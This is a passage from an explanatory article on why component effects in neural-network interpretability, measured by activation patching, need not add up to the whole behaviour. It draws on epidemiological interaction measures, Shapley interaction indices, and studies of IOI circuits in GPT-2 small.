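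Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervention. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and measured the effects. A feature's influence along all paths predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output did, which is further evidence that direct contributions are incomplete. The rank correlation between influence and the measured effect of one feature on another was 0.72. They also disturbed the substitute and the real model in the same way. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but they diverged considerably over later layers.

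These are useful checks of the indirect effects but weaker checks of the direct edges, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as "nearly forced to be confirmed" because the intervention uses the same fixed weights as the graph. The researchers also kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the checks could not detect an omission like that of the matching "Aunt".

### An exact total does not imply independence

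Completeness follows from how the scores are defined. Integrated gradients along the straight line divides the AND, OR and plain-sum networks 50 + 50, just as the Shapley value does, so an exact total is no evidence that the parts act independently.

We can make a list of positive scores complete by dividing each score by their sum. To calculate influence, Ameisen and colleagues similarly take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to total 1. Rescaling the noising effects of the AND network changes them from 100 + 100 to 50 + 50, but corrupting either component still destroys the whole behavior.

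## How can the interaction itself be measured?

Scores that add up to 100 percent can hide how much of a behavior depends on several components at once. Researchers can measure that dependence directly, as epidemiologists have done for pairs of exposures since the 1970s.

### Measures for a pair of exposures

The basic measure is the interaction contrast. For the rates of head and neck cancer among smokers and drinkers, it is 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6 cases.

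Many studies cannot estimate the rates themselves. A case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with people who don't, usually yields only ratios. Epidemiologists therefore use measures that need only relative risks. Here, the rate with both exposures divided by the rate with neither (RR₁₁) is 12. The same ratio is 4 for smoking alone (RR₁₀) and 3 for alcohol alone (RR₀₁). The last column of the table gives each measure's value when there is no interaction, as listed in *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies*.

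| Measure | Formula | Smoking and alcohol | No interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) | RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Attributable proportion | RERI / RR₁₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Synergy index | (RR₁₁ − 1) / [(RR₁₀ − 1) + (RR₀₁ − 1)] | 11/5 = 2.2 | 1 |

The RERI equals the contrast here only because the rate without either exposure is 1. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives an example in which two exposures have a contrast of 2 cases per 100 people in both men and women. The RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women, because the women's baseline risk is half the men's. The sign of a RERI is therefore easier to interpret than its size.

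The attributable proportion is the share of cases among people with both exposures that is due to the interaction. It equals the sum of the two attributable fractions minus their joint effect. For smoking and alcohol, the fractions add up to 142 percent and removing both exposures prevents 92 percent of these cases, so the attributable proportion is 50 percent. Some researchers divide the interaction by the joint effect instead of by all cases, which gives 6/11, or 55 percent. The choice of denominator matters more when the joint effect is small. In a study of breast cancer, alcohol and a gene variant, the interaction accounted for 36 percent of the risk but 70 percent of the joint effect.

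The synergy index divides the joint effect by the sum of the separate effects, and is hard to interpret if one cause is preventive. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the circuit contributes 2.24 logits on its own and the other heads contribute −1.08, which sum to 1.16. The interaction contrast is 2.52, so the joint effect is 3.68 and the synergy index is 3.68/1.16 = 3.2. If the other heads contributed −2.50 on their own and the contrast were still 2.52, the index would be about −9.

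With three exposures, the natural extension compares the effect of all three together with the sum of their separate effects. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* calls the difference the total RERI. It combines the joint terms of the three pairs with the joint term of all three, so separating them also requires the risks for people with exactly two exposures.

These measures are simple, but studies often don't report them. VanderWeele and Knol describe a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals. Of these, 61 percent assessed whether one exposure changed the effect of another, but only one study reported a measure of additive interaction.

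### When a contrast proves that someone needs both causes

A contrast is a difference between averages, but it can sometimes prove a fact about individuals. A sufficient-cause interaction is present if at least one person would fall ill with both exposures but not with either one alone, which means that some causal pie must contain both exposures.

Of the 12 people who get head and neck cancer when exposed to both smoking and alcohol, at least 5 needed both exposures to fall ill. Smoking alone produces 4 cases and alcohol alone produces 3. If nobody needed both, everyone who falls ill with both exposures would also fall ill with smoking alone or with alcohol alone, so there could be at most 7 cases. This conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about individuals, although the rates must reflect real effects of the exposures.

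We can raise the lower bound if we assume that neither exposure ever prevents the disease. The one person who falls ill without either exposure would also fall ill with each one alone, so the 4 and the 3 both include that person. People who don't need both exposures therefore account for at most 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 cases, which leaves at least 6 people who do need both. Under this assumption, any positive contrast proves that some people need both exposures.

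Without the assumption, a positive contrast can also come from people who fall ill only when exposed to neither factor. Each of them adds 1 to the contrast, as does each person who falls ill only when exposed to both. VanderWeele and Knol find it plausible that smoking never prevents lung cancer, but not that alcohol never prevents stroke.

A RERI above 0 is proof if neither exposure ever prevents the disease, and a RERI above 1 is proof in any case. A RERI above 2 proves the stronger claim that some people fall ill with both exposures but not with either one alone or with neither. The value of 6 for smoking and alcohol exceeds all three thresholds. In a study of diarrhea in people infected with rotavirus and the parasite *Giardia*, the RERI is 7.96, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, 3.13, exceeds all three.

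An outcome can depend on two causes together even if neither acts on the other. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease with two independent stages, each with a baseline probability of 1 percent. One factor raises the probability of the first stage to 2 percent, and another raises that of the second stage to 5 percent. The risk of disease is 0.01 percent with neither factor, 0.02 percent with only the first, 0.05 percent with only the second, and 0.10 percent with both. The RERI is 4, although each factor affects only its own stage. Two attention heads can likewise have a large joint term without exchanging information, if a later component requires the outputs of both.

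### Averages can hide interactions

VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification*, derive conditions for identifying biologic interaction, which they note are sufficient but not necessary. Pearce and Greenland's population of two people has one person who needs both factors for the outcome to occur and one for whom either factor is enough. The first contributes +1 to the interaction contrast and the second contributes −1, so the average is 0.

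The same can happen when researchers average patching results over prompts, for example if components A and B form an AND on one prompt and an OR on another.

| Prompt | Noising A | Noising B | Noising both | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 100 | 100 | 100 | +100 |
| Either enough | 0 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| **Average** | **50** | **50** | **100** | **0** |

The last row is the same as it would be for a plain sum. A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that A and B each supply half of the behavior, which is wrong for both prompts.

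Epidemiologists can't avoid this problem by collecting more data of the same kind. With two exposures, there are four combinations, and a person could be ill or healthy under each, which gives 16 possible response patterns. Each person experiences only one combination, so a study yields four average risks, which are too few to determine how common each pattern is. But a researcher can run a network on the same prompt under all four combinations, calculate the contrast for each prompt, and report its spread or average absolute size along with its mean.

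### Interaction and mediation together

The measures so far treat two causes as separate, but one may also produce the other. Epidemiologists handle this with a four-way decomposition, which divides the effect of an exposure into the parts due to mediation alone, interaction with the mediator alone, both, and neither.

VanderWeele and Knol mention gene variants that appear to raise the risk of lung cancer only in smokers. In an invented example, such a variant also raises the share of people who smoke from 30 to 40 percent. Nonsmokers have 1 case per 1,000 people with or without the variant, while smokers have 10 without it and 14 with it. The average risk is 3.7 cases per 1,000 without the variant and 6.2 with it, so the total effect is 2.5 cases, while the contrast is 14 − 1 − 10 + 1 = 4.

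| Part of the effect | Calculation | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither: the variant acts without smoking | 1 − 1 | 0 |
| Interaction only: the variant adds to the effect of smoking that would have happened anyway | 4 × 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Both: the variant causes smoking and adds to its effect | 4 × (0.4 − 0.3) | 0.4 |
| Mediation only: the variant causes smoking, which does the rest | (10 − 1) × (0.4 − 0.3) | 0.9 |
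| **Total** | | **2.5** |

The four parts add up to the total effect. But mediation accounts for 1.3 cases (52 percent) and interaction for 1.6 cases (64 percent), which total 116 percent because the 0.4 cases that need both count towards each.

In a patching experiment, the exposure is the change of prompt and the mediator is the patched component. For the invented head X from the first section, the bypass's 60 percent is the "neither" part, the denoising effect of 30 percent is the "mediation only" part, and the INT of 10 percent is the "both" part. The "interaction only" part is zero because the mediator counts as absent when X has its corrupted value, which it already has in the corrupted run. If the researcher instead defines absence as an output of zero, this part may not be zero, because X may have a nonzero output in the corrupted run.

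### Interaction scores from game theory

Game theorists extended the Shapley value from single players to groups. Researchers mostly use these scores for a model's inputs, but the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the players can also be neurons or filters.

With more than two components, the contrast of a pair can depend on which other components are present. If T is a set of other components, the contrast in the context T is

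Δ(i,j | T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

This equals the joint term m(i,j) when T is empty, and the correction xINT with its sign reversed when T contains every component except i and j. An interaction index has to combine the values for all contexts into one score.

The Shapley interaction index takes a weighted average of them. For n components,

SII(i,j) = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] · Δ(i,j | T),

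where the sum covers every set T that contains neither i nor j. Written with joint terms, it is the sum of m(T) / (|T| − 1) over all sets T that contain both. A term that needs three components therefore adds half its value to each of its three pairs.

This index is not complete. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) explain in *Faith-Shap* that its scores for single components are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the whole score. Adding the scores for pairs therefore gives a different sum unless they total zero. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) describes a modified version, called n-Shapley values, that is complete.

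The Shapley-Taylor index is complete by design. The researcher chooses a maximum group size, here two. Single components then receive only their pure effects m(i), and all larger joint terms go to the pairs:

STI(i,j) = Σ m(T) / [|T| (|T| − 1) / 2], over all sets T that contain i and j.

The denominator is the number of pairs in T, so each joint term is divided equally among its pairs. According to *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), this rule is meant to keep interactions out of the scores of smaller groups. Tsai and colleagues object that it favors the largest groups too heavily.

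Their own index, Faith-Shap, starts from a different aim. It looks for scores e(T), for groups of up to two components, that best predict every coalition value by simple addition. It minimizes

Σ w(S) · [v(S) − Σ e(T)]²,

where the outer sum covers all sets S, and the inner sum covers the groups T inside S with at most two members. The weights w(S) are largest for very small and very large sets, and the prediction must be exact for the empty set and the full set. If the maximum group size is one, the result is the Shapley value.

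The next table applies the indices to an AND, an OR, and a behavior that needs three components together. Each entry gives the score of each single component, then the score of each pair, then the total in parentheses, all as percentages.

| Index, up to pairs | AND | OR | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint terms | 0, +100 (100) | 100, −100 (100) | 0, 0 (0) |
| Shapley interaction | 50, +100 (200) | 50, −100 (0) | 33, +50 (250) |
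| Shapley-Taylor | 0, +100 (100) | 100, −100 (100) | 0, +33 (100) |
| Faith-Shap | 0, +100 (100) | 100, −100 (100) | −17, +50 (100) |

For two components, every index gives the pair +100 for AND and −100 for OR, so any of them can distinguish the two networks, even though the Shapley value gives both the same shares. The indices disagree when a joint term involves more components than the largest group they report. Faith-Shap gives each of the three components a score of −17 percent, although none of them ever lowers the behavior score. These negative scores are corrections that improve the overall fit, so they do not measure harm.

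### Three inputs that matter only together

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) examines three-way XOR, a case in which pair scores are especially misleading. Each of the three inputs is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The paper calculates v(S) by keeping the inputs in S and replacing the others with random bits.

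If even one input is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so v(S) is ½. v(S) equals the true output only when all three inputs are in S. The joint terms for single inputs and pairs are therefore all zero, and the joint term for all three inputs is the true output minus ½, which is +½ or −½.

Aghilar and colleagues prove that, for three-way XOR, the Shapley interaction index gives every pair of inputs +¼ or −¼, while Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair 0. The output is unpredictable without all three inputs, yet someone who looked only at the zeros could conclude that the inputs do not interact. The sign of the nonzero scores depends only on whether the true output is 1 or 0. It can therefore mislead researchers, who commonly interpret a positive pair score as inputs that work together and a negative one as inputs that can replace each other. In three-way XOR, no input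 can ever replace another.

The pair scores are zero only if the index also scores groups of three, where the missing ½ appears. If the indices stop at pairs, they must assign that ½ to smaller groups to satisfy completeness, and the pair scores become ±1/6 for Shapley-Taylor and ±¼ for Faith-Shap.

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that a single number per group cannot describe how inputs work together. Their theorem covers three-way XOR, and they acknowledge that it is not an impossibility result for every model. But even for three-way XOR, the full list of joint terms describes the coalition values exactly with one ordinary number per group, whereas a list that stops at pairs does not.

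### A profile instead of a single score

As an alternative, Aghilar and colleagues give each component three numbers. They measure how much the component improves the result when they add it to each possible set of other components, and take three of these gains: the smallest, the largest, and the gain when no other component is present. Then

unique = smallest gain

redundant = gain alone − smallest gain

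synergistic = largest gain − gain alone.

The three numbers add up to the largest gain. In a plain sum of two equal components, each component's profile is 50, 0 and 0 percent. In an OR, each component adds 100 percent alone and nothing when the other is present, so its profile is 0, 100 and 0. In an AND, the profile is 0, 0 and 100. For three-way XOR, with prediction error as the measure, each input scores 0, 0 and ½.

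The profile makes this distinction but loses completeness, since the largest gains of the two components of an AND add up to 200 percent. It also does not distinguish a component that needs one partner from one that needs two.

### Ten heads and 1,024 subsets

To test the profile on a language model, Aghilar and colleagues chose ten heads from the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small. They ran the model with every subset of the ten intact and the rest mean-ablated, for a total of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. For each subset they averaged the score over 30 prompts, and they repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts. This took about 21 minutes in total on one ordinary processor.

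The table lists five of the heads, with gains in logits. "Alone" means that the other nine heads are ablated.

| Head | Role | Alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
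| L5H5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 1.14 |

Restoring L10H0 alone lowers the score by 0.24 logits, but with the most favorable set of other heads, it raises the score by 0.78. The difference, 1.02, is the head's synergistic score. This fits the name movers' known dependence on earlier heads.

Aghilar and colleagues say that activation patching would nearly miss heads such as L10H0 and L9H9. This is true only of their version, in which a restored head recomputes its output while the other nine heads are ablated. Ordinary denoising inserts the head's clean output instead, and by that measure L9H9 has the largest effect of any head.

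The redundant score can also mislead because it combines replacement by other heads with harm to the answer. If other heads could fully replace L9H6, its smallest gain would be zero and its redundant score would be only 0.15, the gain it provides alone. The remaining 1.21 logits come from a set of heads in which L9H6 makes the answer worse. The score also depends on the worst of 512 sets, which may never occur in normal use.

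For each pair of components, Aghilar and colleagues take the largest positive contrast over all contexts as the synergy score and the largest negative contrast as the redundancy score, so one pair can have both. On average, pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head had a synergy of 0.383 logits and almost no redundancy. The duplicate-token head and the induction head had a redundancy of 0.226 logits and no synergy, as we would expect, since both detect the same repeated name.

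The evidence on heads with the same role is less clear. Aghilar and colleagues describe pairs of these heads as mainly redundant, but in their ten-head results synergy was higher than redundancy for both name movers (0.272 compared with 0.165) and S-inhibition heads (0.200 compared with 0.039). With 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher for both types. The gain from L8H6 alone fell from 0.47 to 0.02 because it was now measured without 25 other heads instead of nine. L10H7, which normally pushes the model towards the wrong name, raised the score by 1.05 logits when it was the only one of the 26 left intact.

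### Finding interactions among many components

Testing every subset is possible for ten heads but not for many more, since the 26 heads have 67 million subsets. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which a researcher could still noise one by one, and 487,344 groups of three.

A contrast requires four runs, and if each uses different random replacement values, the noise can exceed the interaction. Aghilar and colleagues therefore use the same context and replacement values for all four, so that much of the noise cancels. For the 45 pairs among their ten heads, this reduced the variance by a median factor of 886 compared with four independent samples of the same total size, but for three-way XOR it slightly increased the variance.

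Another approach assumes that only a few interactions are large. Kang, Butler and colleagues introduced one such method, SPEX, in 2025. It masks chosen combinations of inputs and uses a technique from error-correcting codes to work out which interactions explain the resulting outputs. SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods, but it needs tens of thousands of model runs.

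ProxySPEX, from the same group and year, uses about a tenth as many runs. It fits decision trees to the outputs of randomly masked runs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because large interactions in language models usually come with smaller ones among the same inputs, which make the large ones easier to detect. A large interaction without smaller ones would be harder to find. ProxySPEX reconstructed the models' outputs about 20 percent more faithfully than methods that score each input separately, and it also found interactions between attention heads.

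The approach that takes the least compute is to label connections without estimating the size of their interactions. Chen and colleagues label each connection as AND, OR or part of a sum (an "ADDER"). Their method needs one circuit search by noising and one by denoising, so it takes roughly twice as much compute as an ordinary search.

However, some structures combine the types in a way that single patches cannot detect. Suppose a behavior needs A together with either B or C. Noising A destroys the behavior, but noising B or C alone does nothing, because the other still works. Denoising B or C alone also does nothing, because A is still corrupted. B and C therefore score zero in both directions, although noising both destroys the behavior.

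## How does the sum depend on the scale, the baseline and the division into components?

The interaction of 6 cases between smoking and alcohol disappears if we multiply effects instead of adding them. Smoking alone makes the rate of head and neck cancer 4 times as high, alcohol alone makes it 3 times as high, and doing both makes it 4 × 3 = 12 times as high. Whether effects add up therefore depends on how we measure them as well as on the causes. In a network, the researcher chooses the scale of the score, the replacement values, the prompts and the list of components, and each choice can change the sum.

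### Two scales for the same rates

Two exposures don't interact on the additive scale if their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. They don't interact on the multiplicative scale if the relative risk with both is the product of the separate relative risks. Logarithms turn products into sums, so on a logarithmic scale smoking accounts for 56 percent of the increase in relative risk from 1 to 12 and alcohol for the other 44 percent. But these percentages are not shares of the cases. Ending smoking would still prevent 9 of the 12 cases, and at least 5 people would still have needed both exposures to fall ill.

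If both exposures affect the risk, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both, according to the glossary *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. For example, relative risks of 4 and 3 would give a joint relative risk of 6 if the effects added and 12 if they multiplied, so they cannot do both. A joint relative risk of 9 would be a positive interaction on the additive scale and a negative one on the multiplicative scale.

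Some interactions exist on every scale. *Annual Research Review*, an article on neurodevelopmental disorders, describes a factor that raises the risk in one group and lowers it in another. Similarly, the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit help while the circuit is intact and hurt once it is gone. No rescaling that keeps the average scores in the same order could make those two effects equal. Such rescaling also can't remove the interaction in the AND and OR networks, because each component has no effect in one context and a large effect in the other.

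The right scale depends on the question. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work favors the additive scale for interaction, partly because it fits the sufficient-cause model and partly because it is more useful for preventing disease. *Annual Research Review* also supports the additive scale for public health, but recommends the multiplicative scale when early risk factors create a vulnerable group on which later ones act. The earlier example of a disease with two independent stages fits this description. The two factors multiply its risk by 2 and 5 separately and by 10 together, so the multiplicative scale correctly shows that neither factor affects the other's stage.

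### Logits and probabilities

For networks, the scale is usually either logits or probabilities. Suppose that two components each add 2 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", whatever the other component does, and that no other answer is possible. If the logit difference is y, the probability of "Mary" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ). The table shows the results for three starting values of y. Each triple gives the score with neither component, with one and with both.

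| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" (percent) | Sum of noising effects on logits (percent of total) | Sum of noising effects on probability (percent of total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, 0 | 2, 12, 50 | 100 | 158 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 12, 50, 88 | 100 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 50, 88, 98 | 100 | 42 |

In the first row, noising either component lowers the probability from 50 to 12 percent, most of the total effect of 48 percentage points. In the last row, it lowers the probability only from 98 to 88 percent. A researcher using probabilities would conclude that the components need each other in the first case and can partly replace each other in the last, although they do the same thing in both. The distortion is even larger with accuracy. If the logit difference starts at −3, the model is right only with both components, so the noising effects on accuracy total 200 percent. If it starts at −1,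 one component is enough, so the effects total 0.

Heimersheim and Nanda make this argument for the logit difference. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on the starting value. They advise researchers to compute several scores and to trust the logit difference most when the scores disagree.

Zhang and Nanda found that the relative size of effects depends on the scale. When they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In one indirect object identification (IOI) experiment, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of 3 percent, so no patch could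 lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Probability therefore missed L11H10, one of the two negative name movers, while the logit difference detected both.

The scale may also explain part of their finding that restoring several MLP layers together had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. The factors of 1.40 to 1.75 were calculated from probabilities. In the first row of the table, the two components don't interact on the logit scale, yet restoring both raises the probability by 2.4 times the sum of the separate increases.

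The logit difference can also mislead, because the corrupted run usually favors the wrong name. A patch that only damages the model can push the two names towards equal probability, which looks like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer separately. Someone who wants to know how often the model will answer "Mary" still needs probabilities, and for that question the two effects and their sum of 158 percent are correct.

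### Close and distant prompts

The corrupted prompt is the baseline for every effect in a patching experiment. As this baseline approaches the clean prompt, the interaction shrinks faster than the effects, because it depends on the product of the change in the component and the change in its bypass. If both changes are a tenth as large, the interaction is about a hundredth as large.

In the earlier example with a squared score, component M contributes 1 to the clean stream and its bypass contributes 2, so the stream is 3 and the clean score is 9. A distant corrupted prompt removes both contributions completely, and a close one removes a tenth of each.

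| Corrupted stream | Total effect | Noising M | Noising the bypass | Sum (percent of total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (distant) | 9 | 5 | 8 | 144 |
| 2.7 (close) | 1.71 | 0.59 | 1.16 | 102 |

The model is the same in both rows, but it is nearly linear over a small enough change. This is why noising and denoising rank heads almost identically when only one word changes, and very differently when the corrupted prompt contains unrelated names.

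A baseline prompt close to the original also hides the effects of some components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that swapping the two names on the IOI task nearly removes the interaction, but also drops all four induction heads out of the top 26. With unrelated names, one of these heads ranks second. A name still occurs twice after the swap, so the experiment measures little of what heads that detect the repetition contribute.

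Patching therefore measures something different with each corrupted prompt. To complete "The Colosseum is in", a model must track the language, the landmark and the kind of fact requested. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the components that track the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that track the landmark. They recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring a model and a wide range of changes for confirming a circuit.

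### What to put in the component's place

Researchers who do not use a paired prompt must choose another replacement value. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt the model. It deletes information the component carried, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a head's output from another sentence may point to a name the current sentence does not contain.

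To reduce spoofing, "Optimal ablation for interpretability" replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average, found by gradient descent. The paper compares this method with other ablation methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, measuring damage as the mismatch with the full model's predictions.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a percentage of damage from this method (median component) | Rank correlation with a paired prompt |
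|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Output on a random prompt from the task | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Output on a paired prompt with other names | 88.9 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100 | 0.907 |

For a typical head or MLP layer, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. Both methods remove all of the component's information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing. Optimal ablation is less convenient for studying sums because the best constant for a component can change when others are missing. The replacement values may therefore differ between removing a group and removing its members one at a time.

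The replacement value also determines which parts of a component's output count toward its measured effect. Suppose a component outputs 1 on every prompt, and a later layer multiplies another component's output by it. Zero ablation makes the product zero, but mean ablation has no effect because the component's mean output is already 1. This may be one reason why Shi and colleagues found that removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit when they used one kind of replacement, but not when they used zeros.

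In other cases the choice of baseline hardly matters. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions among the first four MLP layers on the Greater-Than task, using both mean values and values from the paired prompt as baselines. All six pairwise interactions had the same sign under both baselines, and none changed by more than 0.05 logits.

### States that never occur naturally

A patched run combines activations from two prompts, and the combination may never occur on any real prompt. The total effect compares the clean and corrupted runs, which are both natural, but the effects of single components and their interactions also require patched runs. Epidemiologists who study smoking and alcohol have less of this problem, because there are people who only smoke, only drink, do both or do neither.

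*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a patch can move activations outside their natural range. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge. If we take the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second neuron's value from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. With enough patches, this happens for any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

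The paper also reports that three common intervention methods produce unnatural activations. These activations are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can mislead researchers if they activate a part of the network that no natural input uses. In one small constructed network, adding the average difference between class A and class B to a class B input makes the network answer A, as intended, but in one of the two cases this happens only through a neuron that is inactive on every natural input. In another example, a patch seems harmless in one context but changes the answer in a second.

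Corrupting a prompt with random noise instead of a swapped name can change how much of the score a patch recovers. On clean IOI prompts, the name movers of GPT-2 small give the right name 58 percent of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the token vector of the repeated name, these heads gave 26 percent to the right name and 21 percent to the wrong one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the score, although the same patch recovered all of it when the corruption was a swapped name.

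Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing unnatural activations in a method that learns which directions to patch. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy. They caution that the penalty does not guarantee safety. They also have no general test for harmful cases, because whether a case is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

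*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that grade other models' answers, includes an automatic test that flags patched activations far from a component's natural distribution. It labels them "pernicious" if the patch changes the score by at least 10 percent of the original difference. The flag is useful, but the label is too strong, because a component that matters in normal runs could also produce a large effect when its activation is unusual.

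### The mix of prompts

The strength of a cause depends on how common its partner causes are. With the cancer rates above, if 10 percent of both smokers and nonsmokers drink, smoking adds an average of 3.6 cases of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years. If 90 percent of both groups drink, it adds 8.4. Smoking multiplies the rate by 4 in both populations, so its strength varies only on the additive scale.

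The prompts in a patching study are its population, and the sum depends on their mix. Suppose again that two heads form an AND on some prompts and an OR on the others. If 80 percent of the prompts are AND prompts, each head has an average noising effect of 80 percent, and the two effects sum to 160 percent. If 20 percent are AND prompts, the sum is 40 percent. Noising both heads removes the whole behavior in either case.

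Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much scores vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact noising effect was often about half its mean. With the faster gradient estimates that most circuit searches use, it often exceeded the mean.

They then tested how this affects the circuits that researchers extract from such scores. They repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, drawing prompts at random with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges found in at least one of them. Across three models and three tasks, this overlap averaged only 0.56, compared with about 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased ones. The overlap may be lower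 with resampling partly because a resampled dataset contains fewer distinct prompts.

The search settings also affect which circuit is found. On the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, seven combinations of settings gave circuits whose overlap with a typical one ranged from 0.09 to 1. Most of these circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20 percent of prompts, so they worked reasonably well. On the IOI task, all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so their instability may reflect failed searches more than alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

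### What counts as a component, and of which total?

The list of components affects the sum even if the model, prompts and scale stay the same. For example, A and B each supply 50 percent of the score in the plain sum network, but A could be divided into two parts.

| How the researcher counts A | Noising effects of A or its parts | Noising effect of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one component | 50 | 50 | 100 |
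| As two parts that add | 25 + 25 | 50 | 100 |
| As two parts, both needed | 50 + 50 | 50 | 150 |
| As two copies, either enough | 0 + 0 | 50 | 50 |

The Shapley values of A's parts would sum to 50 percent in every row, although in other networks splitting a component can change its total share.

The sum can be much larger than the whole effect, depending on which components researchers choose. If the whole residual stream is replaced with its corrupted value after any one layer, at every token position, the model gives the corrupted output. Doing this separately after each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small yields 12 effects of 100 percent, which sum to 1,200 percent. Treating the whole network as one component always gives 100 percent. Heads, neurons and MLP layers lie between these extremes. With learned features, the list of components also depends on a separate training procedure, which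 leaves an unexplained remainder that also affects the output.

The percentage also depends on the choice of denominator. In the earlier residual-stream example, the single effects add up to 83 percent of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, but 125 percent of the loss from noising both components.

Similarly, the single effects of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit add up to 119 percent of the loss from noising the circuit and 154 percent of the loss from noising all 144 heads. Neither loss equals the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs, because the token vectors and MLP layers still carry clean information.

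### Several circuits for one behavior

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that the parts researchers have scored belong to a single mechanism. They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On the IOI task in GPT-2, they found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each circuit gave the right answer on every prompt with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 percent of the distinct edges across both. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

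Removing either circuit alone lowered accuracy to about 46 percent, slightly below chance. By this measure, each circuit accounts for all of the model's above-chance accuracy, so their shares add up to 200 percent. Each share correctly measures the effect of removing one circuit, so neither shows that the other circuit is unimportant.

With 20 searches instead of two, the circuits all shared only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one of them. A path of three edges was right on 86.7 percent of prompts by itself. It runs from the token vectors through the first MLP layer to L10H7 and then to the output. Removing any one of these edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. The three single effects add up to less than 1 percent of the joint effect. Removing one edge already breaks the path, so the further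 loss must involve other routes through the same components.

L10H7 is a surprising part of such a path, since it normally pushes the model towards the wrong name. It may succeed here because it suppresses the names it reads, and the wrong name occurs twice. If so, we can learn little about L10H7's usual role from how the path solves the task.

The mix of prompts also matters. When Chen and colleagues excluded the three edges, they could not find a good circuit for the whole task, but they found good circuits for each of the two orders in which the names can appear. The edges therefore looked indispensable only when the dataset contained both orders.

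The main results use accuracy as the score and zero as the replacement value, which allows many solutions. With a search method that uses other replacement values, the lowest overlap between circuits for the same task was 6 percent when they only had to choose the right name, and 34 percent when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token.
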